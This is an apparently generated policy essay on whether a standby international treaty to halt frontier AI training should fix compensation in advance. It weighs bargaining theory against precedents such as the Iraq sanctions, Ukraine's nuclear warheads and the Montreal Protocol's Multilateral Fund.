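# Agreeing Compensation in Advance for an International Halt to AI Training

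## What a halt would cost and what has been proposed so far

In an international halt to AI training, states would agree to stop training AI systems above a set scale. Developers make a model by training it, which means using computers to adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Frontier training, the largest-scale training of the day, takes thousands of specialised chips and produces the most capable models. People who want a halt fear that some future model will escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and that nobody will be able to tell beforehand which one.

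No international agreement to halt AI training exists as of December 2026, but some advocates would like to have one ready. A standby agreement is a treaty that states negotiate in advance, but whose obligations to halt training take effect only when it is activated. Until then, everyone may keep training.

Anyone drafting a standby agreement has to decide how it will handle compensation. Compensation here means anything of value that a party receives because it stops or forgoes AI training, including cheap access to computing power or a legal privilege. The treaty could contain a pre-agreed formula, a rule that fixes before activation who pays whom and how much. It could leave the matter to later bargaining, meaning negotiation after activation, when everyone can see who the losers are. Or it could omit compensation, which would mean either later bargaining or no compensation at all.

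### What a halt would forbid

The losses from a halt would depend on its terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full draft of fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI far beyond human ability. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and any further training of an older model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

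That ceiling is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A cluster of 100,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity) would reach it in under three hours. The draft would therefore stop companies from repeating training runs they have already done, as well as from doing larger ones.

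Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would also have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. In a standby agreement, the 120 days would presumably start at activation. Private owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them, and the coalition's technical body could allow exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Research would suffer more, because states would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on faster or more efficient AI chips, and on the manufacturing advances that make those chips possible.

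How long a halt lasts matters as much as what it bans. Scher and colleagues propose one that could last decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar cap on computing but recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development and the cap could rise in steps. Finke also points out that a cap alone would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models trained under it. A developer could therefore still sell something new each year under Finke's cap, but mostly could not under the Scher draft, which also restricts research.

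### Who loses what

A treaty could pay for some kinds of loss and not others. Sunk spending is money already spent on chips, buildings and power supply that the halt makes less useful, and receipts can document it. Lost profit is what the owner would have earned from models that it now never trains, so estimating it requires a forecast. Lost strategic position is the loss of a company's advantage over its competitors or a state's advantage over its adversaries, and it has no market price.

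The leading developers and their investors have spent heavily on hardware. Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost roughly $3 billion, excluding buildings. A halt would not waste all of that spending, because chips that train models can also run them, and customers would presumably still want the existing models. But an AI chip has a working life of only a few years, so its owner could not simply wait out a long halt.

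Their lost profit is much harder to estimate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a $30 trillion "total addressable market". It had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. A total addressable market is roughly what a company would take in if it won every possible customer, not a forecast. Still, a company seeking compensation would want to base its claim on that figure, while whoever had to pay would prefer to use the profits from those two quarters.

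The loss to the states that host these companies, above all the United States, is larger than the company accounts show. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a cap would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a sustained period. A government that expects this would give up a great deal by signing, and it may also give up its lead in AI. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks of their own plan, along with costs to industry and financial markets. The lead might not disappear at once, because American companies would keep the models they had already trained. Their advantage would stop growing, but it would shrink only as others trained models up to the ceiling or as the existing models aged.

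States and firms that were still catching up have the least past spending to document. A company that has raised money for its first frontier model but has not begun training it has spent little. Yet the halt would hold it under a ceiling that its American rivals had already passed, while those rivals went on selling the models they trained earlier. Under the draft's article on model testing, a state gets no access to models it did not train unless the owner grants it. Openly released models would reduce the loss, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people using them. But a state that wanted its own frontier industry would lose the chance to build one for as long as the halt lasted, and a formula based on past spending would pay it almost nothing.

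The chip-making economies lose customers. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that those chips require. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, another key component, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The Scher draft would let chip production continue under monitoring, but it would also:

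- stop AI chip production at any plant where monitoring is not in place;
- let the treaty's Executive Council cap the world's yearly output of AI chips;
- make each sale of AI chip-making equipment depend on the consent of every Council member, even when both buyer and seller belong to the treaty.

ASML's exports would thus depend on Washington and Beijing agreeing to each sale. These firms mostly supply other people's training, so a rule that pays only those who stop training would not cover them. Scher and colleagues expect Taiwan to follow the treaty from outside, much as it accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A formula that pays "parties" would therefore leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, unless the drafter included it some other way.

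### What the draft treaty offers the losers

None of the draft's fifteen articles creates a compensation fund. The one funding rule covers the coalition's regular budget, which the members of the Executive Council would pay on a scale they choose. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could block any new spending. They are the only payers the draft names, and both are among the states with the most to lose from a halt.

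The commentary and appendices do mention compensation for those who would lose from a halt. Scher and colleagues say the United States might centralise its chips through the Takings Clause of its constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it seizes. American taxpayers would then pay, and companies in other countries would depend on their own law. Elsewhere they suggest that governments may buy chips outright, or may offer subsidised electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. They rate such programmes as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s but give them no role for clusters of 10,000 or more. The programmes are clearly meant to persuade small owners to declare their hardware, and they offer nothing to a company with a $3 billion cluster, which is easy to find without them.

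Researchers fare slightly better. The commentary treats the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a model for helping AI specialists who might lose their jobs in a halt. That precedent concerns the wages of people with dangerous knowledge and has little bearing on their employers' losses.

Scher and colleagues say little about money. They expect most governments to sign once they understand the danger, with sanctions in reserve for those that refuse. The argument that a government should not need payment to help prevent human extinction has some merit. But their commentary concedes that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. A government can be convinced that a halt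 is necessary and still refuse to sign until others agree to bear the cost.

The draft mostly offers such a government permission to go on making, buying and using AI chips under supervision as a member, while sales to non-members face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements, and other proposals offer a share of AI's benefits as a reason to join. Permission to keep its chips is valuable to a state that would otherwise lose them, but it replaces none of the income that the halt takes away. A state that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, so if it accepted the halt first and asked for money afterwards, its threat to leave would be weak.

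### Slowing down at one's own expense

Companies have slowed down without anyone paying them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its model training after the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted the time for better security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend) and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*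 (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Its existing products stayed on sale.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem to have taken it calmly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and it concerns a delay of only weeks with a set date for resuming. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but anyone who had to compensate Anthropic for the six weeks would first need to know how it would otherwise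 have used them.

In return, the companies have asked for government support rather than cash. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and said that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back output. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation on safety. Stan (2026) soon reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, and had built their complaint from the companies' own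 public statements.

David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's lead official on AI until March, wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to get nothing in return for slowing down. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier, and to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also rejected a government approval process that would replace ordinary product liability.

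The cartel remark matters more to a drafter than its tone suggests. A waiver is worth money to the companies that receive it, so granting one in exchange for slowing down is compensation in the sense used here. Competitors who jointly restrict output can also sometimes raise prices and spend less on racing each other. If a halt left the leading companies selling their existing models with no new rivals expected, higher margins would offset part of their loss, and a compensation formula that ignored this would overpay them.

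The companies reply that slowing down hurts a company only if it does so alone. Fudan University, summarizing a report on pausing, explains that a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue falls behind technically and commercially and gains little safety. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei likewise argues in his September essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. That seems right about the leading companies' positions relative to one another, since none overtakes the others if they all stop. But a coordinated halt would still leave training clusters idle and the next models unsold, and chip makers would still lose orders.

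These companies were not offering a halt either. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay that announced the delay, called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In 2026, the companies were willing to bear their own costs for weeks of delay, with products still on the market and a restart in view. A drafter has no comparable evidence about what a company or a state would want in return for stopping for years.

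## Whether to settle compensation before or after the losers are known

A drafter could set the compensation or a rule for calculating it now, while governments are unsure how their AI industries will stand when the halt is activated. This could be done even without knowing what states would want in return for stopping. The alternative is to wait until the losses are visible.

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made the best-known argument for settling terms early. They argued that people agree on a rule more easily when they cannot tell how it will affect them personally. Someone who might end up rich or poor has little reason to hold out for a tax rule that favours the rich. The political scientist Oran Young later applied this "veil of uncertainty" to international agreements. In a standby agreement, a state that might be either ahead or behind at activation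 could accept an even-handed rule for compensating whoever is ahead. A simpler argument for settling early is that no state can yet block a halt that the others urgently need, so none can demand an inflated payment for joining it.

### An example with two states

Suppose a halt is worth 60 to each of two states because it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Whichever state leads in AI when the halt takes effect will lose 100, and the follower will lose 10. As long as each has an even chance of leading, each expects to lose 55 and come out 5 ahead, so both would sign even without compensation.

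At activation, the leader learns that the halt would leave it at −40 and the follower at +50. If the leader can still refuse, it will, and the follower will lose its gain. A transfer of between 40 and 50 from the follower to the leader would give both a reason to take part. If the treaty had already fixed the transfer at 45, each state would be certain to get the 5 it expected when it signed, which most governments would prefer to an even chance of −40 or +50.

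The two states should find it easier to agree on the transfer of 45 before activation than after. If each is equally likely to turn out to be the leader, which receives the transfer, or the follower, which pays it, then raising the transfer from 40 to 50 doesn't change what either state can expect on average. After activation, each state knows which it is, so the leader would gain 10 units from the same increase and the follower would lose 10.

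The two states are unlikely to have equal chances of leading, though. If one has a 70 percent chance, raising the transfer from 40 to 50 gains it 4 on average and costs the other state 4. This gives them a reason to disagree about the size of the transfer, though a weaker one than they will have at activation. The likely leader would also refuse a treaty without compensation, because it would expect to lose 13. In this example, a state refuses once it puts its chance of leading above about 56 percent. The seven-month American lead that Finke estimates suggests that Washington would negotiate as the likely recipient and Beijing as a likely payer. The parties would be less sure who would lose under a treaty that might lie unused for ten years, since so short a lead could change hands several times. Some parties have little uncertainty about their position. The Netherlands, for example, already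 knows that a halt would hurt it through ASML.

The argument for waiting is that a payment fixed at 45 may turn out to be the wrong amount. If the leader loses 108, its net position is −48 before compensation. A payment of 45 leaves it 3 short, so it refuses, although any transfer between 48 and 50 would have kept both states in. With the follower's loss at 10, however, the fixed payment prevents a possible deal only when the leader's loss is between 105 and 110. Above 110, no transfer satisfies both states, so waiting would not have helped. If the leader loses only 70, the follower pays far more than it needed to, but it still gains 5 and stays in.

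A drafter could also fix a rule instead of a number, such as requiring the follower to pay half the difference between the two losses. The follower would then pay 45 when the losses are 100 and 10. It would pay 49 when they are 108 and 10, which leaves each state with a net gain of 1. This rule keeps both states in the agreement whenever any transfer could. But somebody has to measure the losses, and both sides gain by exaggerating. A leader that lost 100 but convinced everyone it had lost 108 would collect 49 instead of 45. A follower that inflated its loss from 10 to 18 would pay only 41. Companies might even build extra capacity to claim compensation for it later.

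Waiting to settle compensation changes the parties' leverage as well as their information. A leader that is still training at activation can threaten to continue until someone pays it, but it has much less leverage once it has stopped, particularly if the withdrawal terms are as strict as those in the Scher draft. Under later bargaining, the leader could therefore be overpaid or get nothing, depending on whether it has stopped training when talks begin.

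### When uncertainty makes everyone refuse

The veil helped in the two-state example because each state expected to gain a little. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) shows how the same kind of ignorance can block a reform that most people would end up liking.

Their subject is trade policy. In a version of their example with round numbers, a hundred voters must decide whether to cut tariffs. Forty work in export industries and know they will gain 1 each. Of the other sixty, twenty will move into the growing industries and gain 1, while forty will lose 1, and none of the sixty knows which group they will be in. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, an average loss of a third, so all sixty vote no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 of the 100 would have gained from it.

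Fernandez and Rodrik assume that these voters care only about the average outcome and that everyone knows how many will win and lose, so neither fear of risk nor confusion explains the result. It fits a pattern they found puzzling in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Businesses there disliked trade liberalisation beforehand, but became its strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it.

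Voters who don't know whether they will gain or lose can also pass a reform that most people will regret. In a second example, ten voters in a hundred are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 0.3 and seventy will lose 0.067. None of the ninety knows which group they are in, so they expect a tiny gain on average and vote yes. Once the seventy discover that they have lost, they can repeal the reform at the next vote. Similarly, states could sign a standby agreement without compensation while each expects to gain, and the losers could leave once activation reveals who they are. Fernandez and Rodrik find that this creates a bias towards the status quo, because people can reverse a reform once they have tried it but learn nothing new from one they rejected.

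Compensation could leave all hundred voters better off under the tariff cut. If the sixty winners each paid 0.7, they would raise 42, enough to give each of the forty losers 1.05. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that after the vote the winners are a majority and can stop paying. Voters who foresee this will discount the promise of compensation and vote against the cut.

States join treaties one at a time, and no majority of governments can impose a halt on the United States by vote. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument does not strictly require majority voting, but it does require that those who care most about the outcome have no easy way to influence it. A few governments negotiating a treaty do have an easy way, because they can use side payments, which are transfers from parties that gain by an agreement to parties that would otherwise refuse it.

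Many countries train no frontier models and would lose little of their own in a halt, so they resemble the forty exporters who are sure to gain. The few states that might be leading at activation resemble the sixty voters who are in doubt. If those states expect to lose on average, they will all refuse, and an even-handed rule among themselves will not help, because it only moves money within a group that loses overall. They would need money from countries that are sure to gain, promised in advance and hard to cancel later. Fernandez and Rodrik's result is therefore a much stronger objection to an early treaty that leaves compensation out than to a pre-agreed formula.

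A halt might also create supporters over time. In a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Ciccone uses the same trade model to argue that people move into whatever activities a reform favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known beforehand who would gain and lose. Companies that spent a halt building products on existing models could likewise come to want it to continue.

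### Losses that only the loser can see

The half-the-difference rule works only if someone can check the losses. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) covers the case where nobody can. It considers one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows only what the object is worth to himself, and either can walk away. The paper proves that no bargaining procedure will produce a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider puts in money. In a halt, the leader can be treated as the seller. It sells its agreement to stop, and the loss it would suffer corresponds to the seller's private value for the object.

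Deals that would benefit both sides can fall through because sellers overstate their costs and buyers understate how much they value the deal. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a seller whose true cost is 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer whose true value is 0.5 offers about 0.42. They do not trade, so they forgo a joint gain of 0.2. In this equilibrium, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 0.25.

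In this case, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can produce larger average gains than this one. It captures about 84 percent of the possible gains, since the deals that fail are the smaller ones. An outsider who wanted to make the remaining deals go through would have to contribute one sixth, as much as the entire average gain from trade.

A price fixed in advance does surprisingly well. If the buyer and seller had agreed on 0.5 beforehand, a sale would go through whenever the cost was below 0.5 and the value above it, which captures 75 percent of the possible gains in this example. Neither side can profit by exaggerating, because its claims no longer affect the price. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows more generally that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The fixed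 45 in the two-state example does fail in some cases where talks could have succeeded. But in the buyer and seller example, even the best possible talks recover only nine percentage points more than a fixed price, before subtracting any losses from delay.

The theorem rests on several assumptions, and a halt meets some of them better than others:

- *Private information.* This seems right. A developer knows more than outsiders about what its next model would earn, and a government knows best how much it fears that model.
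- *Doubt about whether any deal exists.* The possible costs and values must overlap. If everyone knew that the halt was worth more to the follower than the leader could possibly lose, any price in the gap would do. A government convinced that the next model might kill everyone is in that position. One that thinks the risk is modest is not.
- *Unrelated values.* This is doubtful. The leader's lost profit and the follower's fear both depend on how capable the next models would be, so a leader that claims enormous lost profits is also telling the follower that there is more to be afraid of.
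- *A single object.* A halt can have a higher or lower ceiling and a longer or shorter term, which gives negotiators more to trade than a price.

Later work has found ways around the result. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich it is. They find that fully efficient deals are then possible if private information does not change the parties' preferences too much. The paper also reviews studies in which trade approaches efficiency as buyers and sellers become numerous, or becomes efficient because the gains are large and a third party covers any shortfall. The first condition will not help much with a halt, since only a few states could sell their agreement to stop frontier training. A third party with money might help, but a halt protects everyone, including those who refuse to pay for it,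 and Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Laffont and Maskin found a closely related impossibility for public goods.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's introduction contains a more precise argument for settling early. The theorem assumes that each party already knows its own value when it decides whether to take part. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had earlier found procedures that reach the efficient outcome without a subsidy, but a party that already knew its own value might expect to do worse under them than with no deal. A state that signs before it knows its position has no such reason to refuse, provided that it gains on average. For this to work, the state must stay in after it learns that it was unlucky, but a treaty that allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice lets it leave.

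### Why a long halt invites a long negotiation

Bargaining after activation would also take time. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that must agree on one of two deals before they can begin to cooperate. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, so they hold out until one gives in, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. Once they have a deal, each is tempted to cheat, and only the prospect of losing future cooperation deters it.

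Political scientists had long argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future. Fearon's model adds a complication. States that care about the future also fight harder over the terms, since the winner will enjoy the better deal for longer. Let x and y be the share of the benefit that the first state gets under each of the two deals, r the yearly rate at which both states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs to each state of going without a deal. If neither gives in at once, the expected wait is

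(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − x + y)).

In Fearon's illustration, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent. The expected wait is one year, and the states have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within that time. Halving the discount rate doubles the expected wait to two years. These figures describe the model's slowest equilibrium, and in others the states settle sooner. Longer planned cooperation also lengthens the wait, because states that expect to cooperate only briefly have less reason to spend time arguing. Scher and colleagues' halt, which could last decades, would therefore lead to harder bargaining than Finke's fixed period.

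Fearon supports the argument with historical examples rather than a statistical test. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued against giving up the American advantage in the arms race for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms, despite the cost of continuing the arms race. An American official who believes China will fall further behind in AI could reason the same way. Fearon concedes that it is hard to measure how much leaders value the future, and that technical complexity and domestic politics also slow negotiations.

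The restriction to two deals matters most for compensation. Money is easy to divide, so two states that disagree about 40 and 50 can try 45. In models where each side knows the other's position and can make any offer, they typically agree immediately. Delay can return when they do not know each other's position, because a state may hold out to prove that it needs better terms. Governments may also be slow to make new offers if a legislature must approve each one. The two-deal model probably overstates the delay over money, but it would be unwise to expect no delay.

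The terms of the treaty would also affect who suffers from the delay. If training continues while states argue about money, everyone faces the danger that led them to activate the treaty, which should push them to settle sooner. Raising the costs in Fearon's illustration from 5 to 50 cuts the expected wait to about five weeks. But a large cluster could pass the Scher draft's ceiling within hours, so five weeks of continued training would be far too long. If the halt already binds during the talks, the leader bears its losses while the states that should pay it can wait, because they already have what they wanted.

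Early talks face the opposite problem. A formula meant to last for decades is also worth fighting over, and before activation nobody suffers much from delay, so nothing forces the talks to end. They might still succeed because less is at stake. In the two-state example, the difference between 40 and 50 is worth nothing to either state at even odds, 4 when one state has a 70 percent chance of leading, and 10 once the leader is certain. A drafter who wants a pre-agreed formula should therefore try for it while the lead still seems open to change.

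### Who received money for the sanctions on Iraq

Article 50 of the UN Charter leaves compensation almost entirely to later bargaining. The Security Council can order every state to stop trading with a country. A state that faces "special economic problems" from carrying out the order has the right to consult the Council about a solution, but the article does not entitle it to money.

The biggest test of Article 50 came in August 1990, when the Council banned trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait. According to the United Nations' *Economic Assistance to States Affected by the Implementation of the Security Council* (1993), a report by the Secretary-General, 21 states invoked the article, among them India, Poland, Jordan and the Seychelles. They put their combined losses at more than $30 billion. A working group with few resources and little expertise examined the claims. The Council's committee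 then recognised an urgent need in each case and appealed to other governments for help. In March 1991 the 21 states jointly complained that the response fell short of their needs.

Most of the money instead went through the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which the United States had set up and the US Treasury chaired and staffed. The group had no connection with the United Nations, according to a British government answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the UK Parliament. By then donors had pledged $13.4 billion, including $8.8 billion from the Gulf states, and intended $10.5 billion of the total for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. Egypt and Turkey had not applied under Article 50. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the group should move under the UN, a minister replied that this would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1991).

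These three countries also got their promises sooner. Hansard (1990) records that donors had announced about $10.4 billion for them by 5 November 1990. By then, the Council's committee had sent recommendations on only one of the 21 applicants, Jordan.

The donors' reasons were mostly strategic. Egypt sent troops to the coalition against Iraq, and Turkey closed the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil across its territory. MERIP's *Economic Impact of the Crisis in Egypt* (1991), from a magazine on Middle Eastern politics, explains that Western and Gulf governments helped Egypt because its losses had brought it close to economic collapse and threatened major political disruption. Much of the help was debt relief. The United States forgave $7 billion that Egypt owed it, according to Conahan's testimony to Congress, *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991).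 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wrote off another $6.6 billion, although MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991) says Egypt would never have repaid some of it. Syria, which had joined the coalition and had also applied under Article 50, got at least $1 billion from Saudi Arabia.

The episode does support one argument for waiting. Early estimates of the losses were poor, so a sum fixed before the invasion would almost certainly have been wrong. Jordan's government put its losses at $1.56 billion, while some private economists put them nearer $3.5 billion, according to *Jordan Estimates Cost of Crisis at $1.56bn* (1990) in the energy and finance newsletter MEES. Three weeks later, MEES's *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990) reported much higher official totals for both Egypt and Jordan. The American target for aid to the three front-line states rose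 from $10.5 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion in about three weeks, partly because of higher oil prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aid OKd for Nations Hurt by Embargo*.

But waiting did not lead the donors to pay according to measured losses either. The European Community divided $685 million into a $240 million grant for Egypt, a $205 million grant for Jordan and a $240 million interest-free loan for Turkey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War*. Economies of such different sizes probably did not suffer such similar losses. Donors were also slow to pay. By May 1991 they had paid $8.9 billion of the $16.1 billion pledged, according to Conahan. A report from his audit office, GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), put payments at $10.6 billion by October, about two thirds of the pledges.

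Compensation for losses from other sanctions was equally uneven. In 1967 Portugal claimed compensation on behalf of its colony Mozambique for the Council's sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and the Council took no specific action. Zambia, which the Council wanted to support, got a special mission in 1973 and enough aid to cover that year's capital costs in full. In 1993 the Secretary-General appealed to all governments on behalf of six countries hurt by sanctions on Yugoslavia. Eleven had replied by November, and four of those said they could not afford to help.

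The Secretary-General concluded that relief had depended on the political will of those able to give it. Nobody could work out how much of the aid was new money. Some governments wanted a permanent fund that would start automatically whenever the Council imposed sanctions. Others replied that states have no right to compensation for meeting their obligations, and that the Council might be unable to act if it had to find the money first. The second objection has force in an emergency if the money still has to be raised, but a fund that was already full would not delay the Council.

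The 21 applicants nevertheless declared their full adherence to the sanctions. So an international measure can survive even if many of its losers are neglected, at least when the Charter obliges them to comply and most of them have little power. The leading AI states would be harder to neglect, because the United States and China can refuse to join a halt and each has a veto in the Security Council.

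### What Ukraine got for its warheads

Ukraine bargained from a much better position. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the kind designed for long-range missiles and bombers, remained on Ukrainian soil. The United States and Russia both wanted them removed. Ukraine had let Russia remove the smaller, tactical warheads by May 1992 without first settling a price, but it kept the strategic ones while it negotiated.

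In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a Trilateral Statement. Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling, and Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations in return for the warheads' uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million so that fuel deliveries could begin. Russia also agreed to cancel some of Ukraine's oil and gas debts as payment for the tactical warheads. That December, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine assurances that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance in 2014 by annexing Crimea.

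Part of the price was unusually easy to set. The uranium had a known value as reactor fuel, so the parties could calculate at least the civilian value of what Ukraine was giving up. A model that nobody has trained has no known value. The bargaining also took about two years, during which the strategic warheads stayed where they were. States that activated an agreement because the next training run looked dangerous could not spend that long bargaining.

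A leading AI state that was still training at activation would have leverage like Ukraine's in 1993. The Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies would lose orders when other countries stopped training, look more like the 21 applicants under Article 50. Their best chance of payment is probably a formula agreed before activation, while the larger states still want their signatures. The leading state has more reason to wait before settling its compensation, but only if it can keep training until it gets paid. Ukraine probably got something for its tactical warheads because it still had the strategic ones to withhold.

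## How the Multilateral Fund pays countries to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals

The best-known formula for paying countries to stop making something comes from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, destroy that layer. Since 1991 the treaty's Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries to phase out CFCs and two later families of substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and HFCs do not damage it but are strong greenhouse gases. By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

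### How China and India got a fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol had no fund. It gave developing countries ten extra years before their limits began and acknowledged, without details, that they would need money and technology. It also barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. This gave countries that imported CFCs a reason to join, but China and India had less reason because they could make their own. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that producers outside the treaty could even have formed a rival trading bloc. When negotiations on a fund began in 1989, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only developing countries with large CFC use that had joined. One forecast from the time was that India and China would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008.

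China and India argued that rich countries had done the damage and should pay to repair it. *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund* (Tieszen, 2010) puts early estimates of the aid they would need at $1.4 billion for China and $1.96 billion for India. The parties created the Fund in London in June 1990, and China and India made their ratification conditional on raising its opening budget, which all developing countries would share, from $160 million to $240 million. They accepted a modest first payment along with a rule that provided for more later. By July 2009 China had received $851 million, a third of the Fund's money.

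The parties agreed on this formula well before they had to apply most of it. The first CFC limit for developing countries, a freeze at their average for 1995 to 1997, took effect only in July 1999. In that respect the Fund resembles a standby agreement. But it does not support the argument from uncertainty, because everyone in London knew which countries would pay and which would receive. China and India got their terms because they were still outside the treaty and the rich countries needed them in it.

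The United States at first opposed a fund for fear of setting a precedent. Article 10 of the treaty, which governs the Fund, therefore ends with a disclaimer that the arrangement does not prejudice what governments may decide about other environmental problems (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 10*). The disclaimer had little effect. DeSombre found that every major global environmental agreement since then had included aid for developing countries' extra costs. Governments that might have to pay for a halt to AI training would presumably also worry about setting a precedent, and a similar disclaimer should not reassure them much.

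### Which costs the Fund covers

Under Article 10, the Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. Incremental costs are those a country bears by complying, beyond what it would have spent otherwise. Because these costs must be "agreed", a country can claim only those the parties have accepted as eligible, which may be fewer than it actually bears.

The parties adopted a list of eligible costs on 29 June 1990 (ECOLEX, *Appendice I*, 1990). The list includes patents and designs, converting factories, retraining and importing substitutes. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, also lists costs from "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of plants that made the banned chemicals, if nothing replaces that capacity. Higher running costs count only for a transition period. Lost profit is not a category on the list. The Fund's Executive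 Committee decides on costs that the list leaves out.

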